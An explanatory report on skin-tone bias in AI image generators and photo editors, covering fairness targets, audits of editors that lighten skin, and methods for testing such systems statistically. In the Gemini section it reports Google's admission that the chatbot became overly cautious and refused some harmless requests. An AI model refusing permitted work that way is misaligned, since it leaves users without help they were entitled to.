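An image generator learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures, and if most of the people in them have light skin, it will tend to produce light skin. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding by Thong's team that generators trained on face collections with few dark-skinned people reproduce the imbalance. Balestri cites a study in which general online image searches for people returned mostly light skin, with MST shade 2 the most common.

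Training images aren't the only influence on skin tone, however. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were both trained on LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images from the web, yet when prompts named no group, the people version 2.1 generated were on average almost nine points darker. Its developers had changed the part of the system that interprets prompts and loosened a filter for explicit images. Either change could have affected skin tone, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

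Captions can exaggerate an imbalance if people mention race or skin tone mainly when a person isn't white. Suppose a collection has 800 photographs of light-skinned doctors and 200 of dark-skinned ones. Every light-skinned doctor has the caption "a doctor", but half of the dark-skinned ones have the caption "a Black doctor". Only 100 of the 900 pictures captioned "a doctor" then show dark skin. The generator would learn that 11% of people described simply as doctors have dark skin, although 20% of the doctors in the collection do.

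There is some evidence for this. Balestri cites research by Wolfe and Caliskan on CLIP, a model that links pictures with words and that early versions of Stable Diffusion used to interpret prompts. CLIP was more likely to label white and male faces simply "person", and to mention race or gender for others. This shows that the association exists in a component of the generator, but not how much it contributes to the generator's defaults.

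Tuning for attractive pictures is a more speculative cause. Developers can show people pairs of pictures, record which they prefer, and train the generator to produce more pictures like the winners. Suppose a generator draws light-skinned people 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. If a slight preference for light skin raised those odds by 8% in each of ten rounds of training, the share of light-skinned people would reach about 90%:

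$$4 \times 1.08^{10} \approx 8.6, \qquad \frac{8.6}{9.6} \approx 90\%$$

Tuning image generators for attractiveness could reduce the variety of skin tones even if no rater rejected dark skin outright. Wilson and colleagues mention an investigation of three generators in which only 9% of the pictures of "a beautiful woman" showed dark skin, so the generators seem to associate beauty with light skin. They also note that users preferred SD XL's pictures to those of v2.1, although SD XL's skin tones were more uniform. But neither finding shows that tuning for attractiveness caused the lack of variety. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since one program that rates pictures gave synthetic faces higher scores when their skin was darker.

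### Which mix of skin tones would be fair?

A tester needs a target to judge a batch of pictures against. The table shows what five kinds of target would mean for 100 pictures of "a doctor". The population figures are approximate, and the occupational figures come from an example by Nizam and Davis in which a language model looked up the racial mix of doctors.

| Target | What 100 pictures would show |
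| --- | --- |
| Even spread | Ten people of each MST shade |
| National or world population | For the United States, about 13 Black people and fewer than 60 non-Hispanic White people. For the world, about 60 people of Asian origin and nearly 20 of African origin |
| Actual make-up of the occupation | About 6 Black people, 20 Asian people and 55 White people |
| Historical accuracy | Nothing definite without a date and place. For "a doctor in Vienna in 1900", almost everyone would have light skin |
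| Target declared by the user | Whatever the user chose, such as 50 dark-skinned people for a clinic where half of the patients have dark skin |

An even spread guarantees that people of every skin tone appear, but the mix depends on what the tester divides evenly. In a set of 100 people, equal numbers of each MST shade would put 40 people in the four darkest shades. Equal numbers of the four racial groups in the study by Mucher and colleagues would give 25 Black people, whose skin could be any shade.

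Developers who want a generator's images to match a population must choose which population. Mucher and colleagues point out that the many Asian people in Stable Diffusion's images would be less surprising when compared with the world than with the United States. But if a company with users in Lagos and Warsaw matched the world average, neither group would get pictures that look like their own city.

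Matching an occupation's current demographics suits a user who wants to know what doctors look like now, but, as with lawyers, it also reproduces past exclusion. The right mix also depends on the place, since 55% White doctors is plausible for the United States but not for the whole world.

Targets based on official statistics usually specify race, so a generator could meet one with six Black doctors who all had light brown skin.

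The defaults Balestri found are hard to defend under any of these targets. The prompt "a person" gives no occupation, date or place, so the images have no specific facts to match. A batch that is about 96% white would be right only for a user who had asked for it, since it is far from an even spread and from the populations of both the United States and the world.

US law may limit who can impose a demographic target. Mucher and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court, in a university admissions case, rejected choosing people so that an institution mirrors its community's racial mix. They add that a public body that required AI companies to meet a demographic target could be forcing them to express a message, which the US Constitution rarely allows. They argue that publishing measurements is legally safer, because a school or city can then decide which generator to buy without dictating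 what it draws.

### What went wrong with Gemini?

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with dark skin, as Wilson and colleagues recall. Google had corrected for light-skinned defaults without allowing for context. It stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people about three weeks after introducing the feature.

Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a company blog post that month. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnic group. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range would clearly be wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical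 setting, should produce an accurate picture.

A crude rule, such as adding a random ethnic group to every prompt about people, could produce the same mistake even when it works as intended. For "a person walking a dog", which leaves the person's appearance open, the rule would produce a varied set of dog walkers. But "a German soldier in 1943" does not leave appearance open, and the rule would produce soldiers who misrepresent both the German army and the people its government persecuted.

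Google's stated aims therefore combine two of the targets in the table: accuracy where the prompt implies a particular appearance, and variety where it doesn't. That seems better than applying either target to every prompt, but it is hard to decide which prompts imply an appearance. "A Viking" and "a Roman emperor" do so more strongly than "a medieval sailor", who could have come from almost anywhere.

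In August 2024, Google began letting paying users generate images of people again with Imagen 3, a new version of its image generator. It kept some restrictions, including on realistic pictures of identifiable people and of children. Balestri's results from January 2026 show little of the variety Raghavan had described, but they don't prove that Google stopped aiming for it, because Balestri used Google's service for developers, not the chatbot, and a chatbot can add instructions to a prompt before it reaches the generator.

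### Can users set the target themselves?

Nizam and Davis propose that users declare the target, so that anyone can see what a system was aiming for and check how close it came. Their method works with existing generators and needs no retraining:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal numbers of each skin tone or the actual make-up of an occupation.
2. If the target requires statistics, a language model looks them up, names its sources and gives a confidence score.
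3. The language model rewrites the prompt as several more specific ones, such as "a doctor with light skin" and "a doctor with dark skin". The system then generates pictures from each in the right proportion.
4. Software measures the skin tones in the pictures and compares them with the target.

For targets that specify skin tone, the comparison uses an alignment error, where 0 is a perfect match:

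$$\text{alignment error} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of skin-tone groups, $p_i$ is the share of pictures in group $i$, and $q_i$ is the target share. Suppose the target is one third each of light, medium and dark skin. A batch with 70% light, 25% medium and 5% dark skin has an error of 0.22, while one with 40% light, 35% medium and 25% dark skin has an error of 0.01.

Nizam and Davis tested their method with 36 prompts on DALL-E 2 and three generators based on Stable Diffusion. When the target specified skin tones, the method produced pictures closer to it than the original prompts did. It also did better than other methods that leave the generator unchanged, for both high-status and low-status jobs. When the target specified races, skin tones moved in the expected direction, but the researchers don't claim that the pictures matched the target, because race doesn't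 determine skin tone.

The alignment error does not depend on the order of the groups. With a target of one third each, a batch with 50% light, 33% medium and 17% dark skin has the same error as one with 33% light, 50% medium and 17% dark, although the first is lighter overall. Maurya and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which avoids this problem by measuring how far along the scale the faces would have to move to match the target.

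The system can also leave small groups out of small batches, because it multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds to a whole number. If 5.8% of doctors are Black and a user asks for four pictures, the result is 0.23, which rounds to zero, so nobody who asks for four doctors would see a Black doctor. If the system instead chose each doctor's race at random in the same proportions, about one batch in five would include a Black doctor.

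The method could also repeat Gemini's mistake. When the language model can't find reliable statistics, the system by default aims for an even spread of skin tones. That makes sense for "a smiling person", but for soldiers in a particular historical army, missing statistics don't mean that every skin tone was equally common. The user can override the default, but only after noticing the problem. (The method also depends on whether a generator obeys a request for dark skin, which is a separate question.)

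A declared target can be unfair, and Nizam and Davis don't claim otherwise. A user could declare that every CEO should have light skin, and the system would help produce those pictures. Others can see the target only if the user or the company publishes it with the pictures.

### Who controls the picture?

Adding dark-skinned people can bring a set of pictures closer to its target, but it doesn't give dark-skinned people control over how they appear. The reaction to Emma, an AI avatar that the Seattle company Nuance Labs released on 9 November 2026, shows why this matters. Emma looks like a young Black woman, talks with users by video and reacts while they are still speaking. Hill (2026) reported in *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* that some critics had called the avatar "digital blackface" within a week of the release. The term compares the use of Black people's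 images or mannerisms online with the old practice of white performers painting their faces to imitate Black people.

Emma's face and voice come from a real actress, Courtney Goffney, so she isn't a typical generated person. According to Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the actress worked with the company to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks, while the company designed the avatar's personality. Goffney told Newsweek that she had auditioned for the role and was happy to be the person behind Emma, but stressed that she is "completely separate from Emma" (Skinner, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, 2026).

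In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, Jalloh (2026) accepts that Goffney consented and that the company paid her, but asks who took part in the decision to make Emma Black. The company says it considered more than 200 performers, so it may have chosen Goffney for her performance rather than her race. Jalloh's stronger point is that Goffney agreed to a licence without being able to know what her face will be used to say in two years or who might buy the company.

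Other critics object to the role itself. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, compares Emma to the "mammy", an American stereotype of a Black woman who exists to comfort other people. Many users say whatever they like to Emma. Nuance Labs counted over a million conversations with Emma and a second avatar, Nora, in two weeks. The company designed Emma to disagree with users, and Goffney told Newsweek that she likes how Emma pushes back against rude comments, but the company decides how much it pushes back.

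Goffney won some control over Emma. Courquet-Lesaulnier reports that Goffney asked for limits on Emma's discussion of politics, race and religion to keep the avatar's identity separate from her own. Goffney described Emma as "clearly Black" but said the avatar won't discuss that with users. The limits help protect Goffney from having opinions on race attributed to her, but they also leave users with a Black character who avoids talking about being Black. When a generator invents a dark-skinned person from a text prompt, no actress is involved who could ask for such limits.

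## Do image generators and photo editors keep the skin tone they are given?

Image generators and photo editors often fail to keep the skin tone they are given. In a 2025 test, three image generators produced the skin tone named in the prompt in only 56% to 61% of pictures. In a 2026 test of photo editors, AI judges rated the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of edited portraits, although people who checked a sample saw a smaller change. Both tests measured skin-tone fidelity, which is how closely an output keeps the skin tone of the request or source photo. A failure of fidelity can show up in a single picture, unlike a tendency to favor certain skin tones when the prompt doesn't specify one.

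### TrueSkin's six categories

*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) presents a dataset of 7,299 pictures sorted into six skin tones: dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale. Six annotators from different ethnic backgrounds judged each person's actual skin tone, allowing for the lighting, and the dataset includes only pictures on which at least four agreed. Lu first tried the MST scale and an older scale with 36 shades, but the annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the pictures.

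Only 1,790 of the pictures are photographs. The image generator FLUX.1-dev made the other 5,509, including 92% of the pictures in the "dark" category. The "true" skin tone for most of the dataset is therefore only what the annotators inferred from the scene. The dataset also leaves out disputed pictures, which makes it easier than ordinary photographs would be.

### Can AI models name a skin tone?

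Lu showed the pictures to five multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, and asked each for a one-word description of the person's skin tone. The models were right 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 25% for a formula based on ITA and 17% for random guessing. They often called brown skin dark. They rarely recognised tan or medium skin, which they tended to call brown or light, and they usually failed to recognise pale skin too.

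Some of these errors may come from vocabulary, since few people would describe anyone's skin as "medium" in one word. Lu scored "beige" as medium, "black" as dark, and "white" and "Caucasian" as light, so a model could be marked correct for naming a race. But the models did about as well when they could choose from the six labels, so vocabulary isn't the whole explanation.

### Do generators follow a requested skin tone?

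For the generation test, ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts for each combination of skin tone and gender. Each prompt named a skin tone, such as "pale skin", and the prompts varied in hairstyle, clothing, lighting and background. Three generators each made two pictures per prompt, or 1,200 pictures per generator, and annotators labelled them the same way as the dataset.

| Generator | Pictures with the requested tone | Typical size of a miss | Main weakness |
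| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 61% | 1.2 categories | Dark skin came out brown, and light skin often came out too dark |
| SD3 Large Turbo | 58% | 1.5 categories | Confused the middle tones |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 1.6 categories | Light tones |

The size of a miss follows from the mean squared error that Lu reports, which counts a picture two categories off as four times as bad as a picture one category off. Dividing it by the share of wrong pictures and taking the square root gives the typical miss. For SDXL:

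$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60}{0.39}} \approx 1.2$$

SDXL and FLUX.1-dev differ by only five percentage points in accuracy, but FLUX.1-dev makes larger errors. An error of one category may be a matter of wording, because "light" and "pale" mean nearly the same thing to many people. Producing tan skin when the user asked for pale is more clearly a mistake.

Other words in the prompt also affected skin tone. FLUX.1-dev produced pale skin in 49 of the 200 pictures for which the prompt specified it. When the prompt also mentioned things like snow or night, it did so in 33 of 40 pictures. If those 40 were among the 200, the rate for the rest was 10% (16 of 160). Mentioning braided hair tended to make the skin darker, even when "pale" was the only skin tone in the prompt.

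Lu attributes this to the training pictures, in which people with braids more often have dark skin and people with pale skin more often appear in cold places. That seems likely for braids, although there is no count of how often they had this effect. The effects of snow and moonlight could have another cause, because both change the light on a face. The annotators tried to allow for lighting, but moonlit skin may still have looked pale to them.

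### What did training on the dataset improve?

Training helped recognition much more than generation. A small neural network trained on TrueSkin named the right category for 74% of the pictures held back for testing, and only 2% of its answers were off by more than one category. Those pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures, though. On Fitzpatrick17k, a separate collection of medical photographs, its accuracy was 31%, and 79% of its answers were within one category. (The two sets of categories don't match exactly, which accounts for some of the drop.)

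Further training on TrueSkin made SDXL modestly better at producing the requested skin tone. Its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.8%, or 44 more correct pictures out of 1,200, and its mean squared error fell from 0.60 to 0.48. SDXL still missed the requested tone in more than a third of its pictures.

### The "professional" photo

A photo editor can change how a real person looks without being asked. The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023) describes the best-known case. Rona Wang, a 24-year-old Asian MIT graduate, uploaded a picture of herself to the app Playground AI. According to NDTV, her prompt was "Give the girl from the original photo a professional LinkedIn profile photo." The app gave her paler skin, blue eyes and dark blonde hair, which she said "made me look Caucasian".

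*Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI* (Caldwell, 2026) reports a similar complaint by a Nigerian-Australian model, who is suing a former employer for allegedly using AI to "whitewash" him in advertisements. *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes* (Michelle, 2026) identifies him as Elii Emeghebo and the company as the menswear retailer Peter Jackson.

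### How did the portrait-editing audit work?

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, from February 2026, tested how often photo editors lighten skin and whose skin they lighten. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups.

They wrote 20 prompts, none of which mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Ten were requests to show the person in a job, such as senior executive, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten suggested vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, growing old or receiving free food. Three editors whose models anyone can download (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) applied every prompt to every portrait, producing 5,040 pictures.

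Two AI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared each edited image with its original. They scored the success of the edit and any change in skin tone, race, gender and age from 1 to 5. For skin tone, 3 meant no change, 4 meant slightly lighter and 5 meant at least two shades lighter.

| Source portraits | Edited pictures with lighter skin |
| --- | --- |
| Black and Indian | 72% to 75% |
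| East Asian | 54% |
| White | 44% |

Each race supplied the same number of pictures, so the rates for the other three groups can be estimated from each editor's overall rate, which was between 62% and 71%. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian portraits must have averaged roughly 70% to 77%. Many people in these groups have lighter skin than most Black people, so the editors apparently didn't lighten faces more often the darker they were. The audit can't settle this, because it grouped people by race instead of skin tone and included only 12 faces of each race.

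### Did the editors lighten skin as often as the AI judges reported?

Probably not, partly because of how the researchers combined the two judges' scores. When the scores differed by one point, they rounded the average up, so a picture given a 3 and a 4 counted as lighter, and one given a 2 and a 3 counted as unchanged.

This rule can make random scoring errors look like lightening. Suppose an editor leaves the skin tone unchanged in 100 pictures, and each judge independently scores 10% of them one point too light and 10% one point too dark. Leaving aside the rare cases where the judges err in opposite directions, about 17 pictures would count as lighter and one as darker.

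The researchers also asked 30 people to check the results, with three rating each picture. On 500 of the edited portraits, their skin-tone scores averaged about 3.2 for all three editors, while the AI judges' averages ranged from 3.5 to 3.6. People saw roughly a third of the shift that the AI judges saw. But their scores also differed significantly by race, in the same general direction as the AI judges' scores, so the unequal treatment is better established than the figure of 62% to 71%.

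### Silent failures and stereotypes

One of the two editing failures the researchers distinguish is "soft erasure", in which the editor returns a picture but makes little or none of the requested change. For example, when asked to show a Black man in his forties with a disability, one editor returned a picture nearly identical to the original. Soft erasure occurred in 22% of Step1X-Edit's pictures, 6% of FLUX.2-dev's and 3% of Qwen-Image-Edit's. The true rates may be higher, since people rated the edits less successful than the AI judges did.

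In "stereotype replacement", the editor changes the person's apparent race or gender without being asked. In one picture of a Black woman in her thirties as an executive, the editor changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan and also changed her hair texture. The AI judges flagged at least an ambiguous change of race in 14% of pictures based on Indian portraits and 1% of those based on White ones. The scoring counted any change of apparent race or gender, whether or not it matched a stereotype about the job, so it can't prove that the changes followed stereotypes.

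An editor that ignores a request can seem more faithful, because an unchanged picture keeps its skin tone. Step1X-Edit had the lowest rate of race change, at 8%, but it also ignored the most requests. Comparing only successful edits would be fairer.

### Does describing the person help?

The researchers tried adding a description of the person to the prompt. Gemini described the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features in the source portrait, without naming a race. One description began, "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The researchers report results by race only for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's race the most.

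With the descriptions, the skin-tone score still fell by 0.72 points for Black portraits, 0.68 for Indian ones and 0.03 for White ones. The average drop across all seven groups was about 0.46 points, from a starting score of 3.7, so the descriptions reduced the lightening but did not eliminate it.

The reported improvement in race change is harder to believe. Scores reportedly fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.87 on average across the seven groups. But FLUX.2-dev's average score was 1.62 before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.62 if both averages describe the same balanced set of pictures. Human raters also saw less change with the descriptions, so the remedy probably does reduce race change, even if by less than reported.

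The descriptions lowered edit success by 0.43 points on average, so some of the improvement may have come from editors doing less of what the prompt asked. The remedy also creates extra work for the users whose faces the editors are most likely to change. The researchers conclude that editors should preserve a person's appearance unless the user asks for something else.

### Is it lighter skin or just brighter light?

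An editor that turns a snapshot into an executive's portrait might add studio lighting, which would make anyone's skin look lighter. The audit can't rule out lighting as the cause because it relied on judgements of skin tone and did not measure colours.

Some of the audit's findings are hard to explain by lighting. Brighter light doesn't narrow a nose or change the texture of hair, and the audit includes examples of both. The same increase in light should also lighten light skin more than dark skin. With 20% more light, skin with an L\* of 78 gains about 6 points, while skin with an L\* of 40 gains about 3.5. Yet the judges saw lightening least often in White portraits. Lighting could still explain this pattern if the editors added more light to darker faces, as some webcams do.

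Lightness alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but colour can help. If $k$ times as much light falls on a face, its colour values change as follows, as long as no part of the picture is extremely dark or overexposed:

$$L^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,(L^* + 16) - 16$$

$$a^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,a^*, \qquad b^*_{\text{new}} = \sqrt[3]{k}\,b^*$$

More light therefore makes skin more colourful as well as lighter. Chroma measures colourfulness as a colour's distance from grey, $\sqrt{a^{*2} + b^{*2}}$. *The Skin-Restricted Reinhard Transform* (2026), a paper on recolouring skin in photographs, gives the average colours of a dark and a light skin texture. The table compares two edits that bring the dark texture to the same lightness. One adds light, and the other replaces the skin's colour with one halfway between the two textures.

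| Version | L\* | Chroma | ITA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original dark skin | 39.6 | 32.7 | −22° |
| Same skin, 2.4 times as much light | 58.6 | 43.9 | 14° |
| Lighter skin, same light | 58.6 | 28.3 | 21° |

Brightening the light and lightening the skin both move the face from "brown" to "tan" on the ITA scale, so an auditor who reported only ITA categories would treat the two edits as the same. Chroma distinguishes them because it rises when the light gets brighter and falls when the skin gets lighter.

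But chroma isn't conclusive, because equally light skin can have different undertones. The same paper's warm third texture has an L\* of 60.9 and a chroma of 39.4, values not far from those of the brightly lit dark skin in the table. An editor that increases the whole picture's colour saturation would also raise chroma without adding light.

A more direct test compares the skin with something else in the same light that the editor shouldn't have changed, such as a white collar or the whites of the eyes. Suppose the skin reflects 10% of the light and the collar 50%. Doubling the light doubles the brightness of both, so the collar stays five times as bright as the skin. If the editor instead makes the skin reflect 20%, the collar will be only two and a half times as bright. The tester has to convert pixel values to amounts of light first, because the two aren't proportional. The test doesn't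 work if the editor has replaced the collar or whitened the eyes.

When the picture contains no such reference, a tester could use TRUST to remove the effect of the lighting and compare skin colour before and after the edit. Schneider and colleagues cite a test in which a face generator designed to change the lighting in a picture also tended to lighten people's skin.

### Can an editor change the colour of skin without lightening it?

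*Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (Lee, 2026) studied a network small enough to retouch photos on a phone. Lee made 70 portraits too bright and less colourful, let the network restore them, and compared the results with the originals. The test flagged 52 of the restored portraits as too green. On average, the a\* value, which falls as a colour gets greener, was 7 points too low in the skin and less than 1 point too low in the rest of the picture.

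Most of that shift came from the test itself. The brightening had destroyed some of the red in the skin, so even a perfect reversal of the other changes would have left it 6.9 points too green. But the network also made skin slightly greener in undamaged portraits, by 1.5 points on average across 70,000 pictures. The test flagged a larger share of the light-skinned portraits (25 of 27) than of the dark-skinned ones (5 of 11).

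Penalising the network during training for excess green on skin cut the number of flagged portraits from 52 to 1. A standard score for how closely whole pictures match their originals got slightly worse, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the version with green skin. The penalty also overcorrected undamaged portraits, making the skin 4.4 points pinker and increasing the overall colour error. Testers therefore need to measure skin separately from the rest of the picture, and to measure total colour error as well as the specific error being corrected.

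### What about newer editors?

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) is the largest recent test. It covered about a million pictures from six editors, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's SeedEdit 3.0. Each portrait went through four edits in a row, such as a new hairstyle, a hat or a turn of the head, and an AI model counted the unrequested changes.

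All six editors made unrequested changes, and they generally made the most when editing dark-skinned men. In sessions that mixed different kinds of edit, Nano Banana made 39 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 21.5 for light-skinned men. The skin-tone comparison used photos of only 16 dark-skinned men, and the AI model that counted the changes agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. If the model made more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, it would have exaggerated the gap. Nair and colleagues tracked hair, facial hair, glasses, hats and pose, but not skin tone, so their test doesn't show whether the editors lightened anyone's skin.

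In October, BBC Wales tested five chatbots on photographs of people with visible differences, a term that includes scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences when asked to "make this person normal", while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph. "Normal" is a little like "professional" in Rona Wang's prompt, since it leaves the person's appearance up to the software. Unlike Wang's prompt, though, the BBC's explicitly asks for a change to the person.

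The portrait-editing audit and the test by Nair and colleagues did not include newer editors such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0, which *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) compares. These editors may keep skin tone better or worse than the ones tested.

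## How should a system that recognises or generates skin tone be tested?

A useful test compares groups under the conditions in which people will really use the system, with enough pictures to tell a genuine gap from chance. For software that analyses or matches faces, a tester should:

1. Name the task and the harm to look for.
2. Decide whether to compare people by skin tone, race or both.
3. Photograph everyone in the same range of lighting.
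4. Have several trained annotators rate each person's skin tone.
5. Fix the threshold at the value the operator will use.
6. Report errors for each group and combination of groups, with the uncertainty.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the software, camera or threshold.

Image generators and photo editors need a different set of tests.

### What should the test compare?

Suppose a university is choosing software to detect students' faces through their webcams during exams. The main harm is that a student can't take her exam, so the tester should count missed faces. A police force would care more about false matches.

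The university should compare students by skin tone, because cameras often underexpose dark skin. The police force should compare people by race or ancestry as well as by skin tone, because the largest gaps in false matches don't follow skin tone closely. To separate the effects of skin tone and race, a test needs people who don't fit the usual link between them, such as light-skinned Black people and dark-skinned South Asian people. If everyone with dark skin in the test is Black, no statistical method can show whether errors are related to skin tone or to race.

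Both tests should also split the results by gender, since the errors in *Gender Shades* fell mostly on darker-skinned women. Testers should choose which groups to compare before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep dividing people into smaller groups until one looks bad by chance.

### How should testers collect and label the pictures?

Each volunteer should appear in the same set of conditions, such as a bright office, a bedroom with a dim yellow lamp and a seat in front of a window. If the light-skinned volunteers sent studio portraits and the dark-skinned ones sent phone snapshots, the test would partly measure the difference between studios and phones.

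Annotators should rate skin tone from different pictures than those used to test the software. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), the international standard for testing biometric systems across demographic groups, warns against inferring a person's group from the test picture, because a flaw in the picture can affect both the label and the software's result. For example, underexposure makes a face look darker and also harder to detect. Annotators would then label some light-skinned people as dark-skinned, and the software's failure to detect their faces would be wrongly attributed to dark skin. A separate, well-lit reference photograph reduces this problem, and a colormeter reading is better still.

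About ten annotators from several regions should rate each reference photograph, because annotators in different countries disagree systematically. Testers should publish the scale, the annotators' backgrounds and how often they disagreed. Of the 50 computer vision papers Barrett et al. reviewed, eight didn't name the scale and seven didn't make clear who did the rating.

Software can label a larger collection, but its labelling errors carry over into the results. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, argue that more reliable labels make fairness estimates less biased and less variable.

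### Why fix the threshold?

A tester should apply the operator's threshold to everyone. Some studies instead pick a separate threshold for each group to maximise that group's accuracy. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such figures so that readers can compare its results with older work, but warns that they make software look fairer than it is. A real system would need each person's group label before it could choose the right threshold.

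Scores that summarise performance over every possible threshold can also lead a buyer to the wrong product. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compared two face recognition algorithms, ArcFace and FaceNet. FaceNet had the better overall score, but ArcFace recognised more genuine pairs at a strict threshold that let only 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers match. Both differences were too large to be explained by chance. A bank that needed the strict threshold would have chosen the worse algorithm for its purpose if it had looked only at the overall score.

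Operators sometimes change the threshold, as British police chiefs did, so the results should also cover any other threshold they might plausibly adopt.

### How many pictures are enough?

Suppose the exam software misses 5% of light-skinned faces and 10% of dark-skinned ones. The number of pictures that a tester needs in each group to detect this gap is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

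where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. In this example:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

A test of all ten MST shades for two genders has 20 groups, so it needs about 8,600 pictures, far more than Twitter used in its first cropping test. A tester with less money could use three bands of skin tone (shades 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10), which would reduce the total to about 2,600, but the average for a band could hide a failure confined to one shade.

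These figures assume that every picture shows a different person. Five pictures of one student tell the tester less than pictures of five students, because software that misses her once will probably miss her again. The usual correction multiplies the number of pictures by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same person. With five pictures each and a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs three times as many pictures, or about 1,290 pictures of 258 people in each group.

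Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester makes 20 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she should expect one on average even if the software treats everyone alike. Reducing the risk to 0.25% per comparison keeps the risk of any false alarm at about 5%, but she then needs about 820 pictures per group instead of 430.

Measuring rare errors requires far larger tests. To tell a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, a tester needs about 235,000 pairs of strangers in each group. A group of 700 people supplies enough pairs, since they can be combined into 244,650 different ones. But each person appears in 699 of those pairs, so a few people whose faces resemble many others can dominate the result. The margin of error therefore has to reflect the number of people as well as the number of pairs.

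A group with no errors at all can still have a problem. If the software misses 3% of faces, the chance that it misses none in 100 pictures is

$$0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%$$

A perfect score on 100 pictures rules out error rates much above 3%, but not 3% itself. For a perfect score on a different number of pictures, dividing 3 by that number gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible.

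### When is a gap small enough to pass?

Some testers call a system fair unless the gap between groups is larger than chance would explain. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), for example, uses sampling variability to judge whether products treat groups equitably. This works in a large study, but small tests rarely find a statistically significant gap, so as a general rule it favours systems tested on few people.

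It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, and to pass the system only if the whole margin of error is below that limit. Suppose the software misses 5% of 430 light-skinned faces and 6% of 430 dark-skinned ones. The gap is 1 percentage point, but the 95% margin of error is 3 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 4. If the university tolerates at most 2 points, the software hasn't passed yet, even though the gap isn't statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) also combines a test of whether each subgroup differs from everyone else with a test of whether the difference can be distinguished from sampling noise.

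Comparing arbitrary groups can help show whether a gap in accuracy between skin tones could be due to chance. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tested face recognition on a collection without demographic labels, dividing people by the first letter of their names instead. Accuracy was 90% for names from A to F and 83% for names from S to Z. A name's first letter can't plausibly make a face harder to recognise, so chance or the particular people in each group must have caused the gap. A tester who finds a 7-point gap between skin tones should divide the same people at random a few hundred times and see how often a gap that large appears.

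### Can three measures choose three different systems?

Even with exact error rates, testers have to decide how to compare them. The rates in this table are invented.

| System | Light-skinned faces missed | Dark-skinned faces missed | Ratio | Difference | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5% | 3% | 6.0 | 2.5 points | **3%** |
| B | 2.5% | 4% | 1.6 | **1.5 points** | 4% |
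| C | 4% | 6% | **1.5** | 2 points | 6% |

System C has the lowest ratio, B the smallest difference and A the lowest error rate for its worst group. But A has a lower error rate than B or C for every group. Compared with choosing A, a university that chose C because of its ratio would double the risk for dark-skinned students and multiply it by eight for light-skinned ones.

For exam software, I would therefore look first at the group with the highest error rate. The gap between groups matters more when people compete for the same thing, such as a place in a cropped photograph, because one person's gain is another's loss. In either case, readers need the error rates themselves because they can't work them out from a ratio alone.

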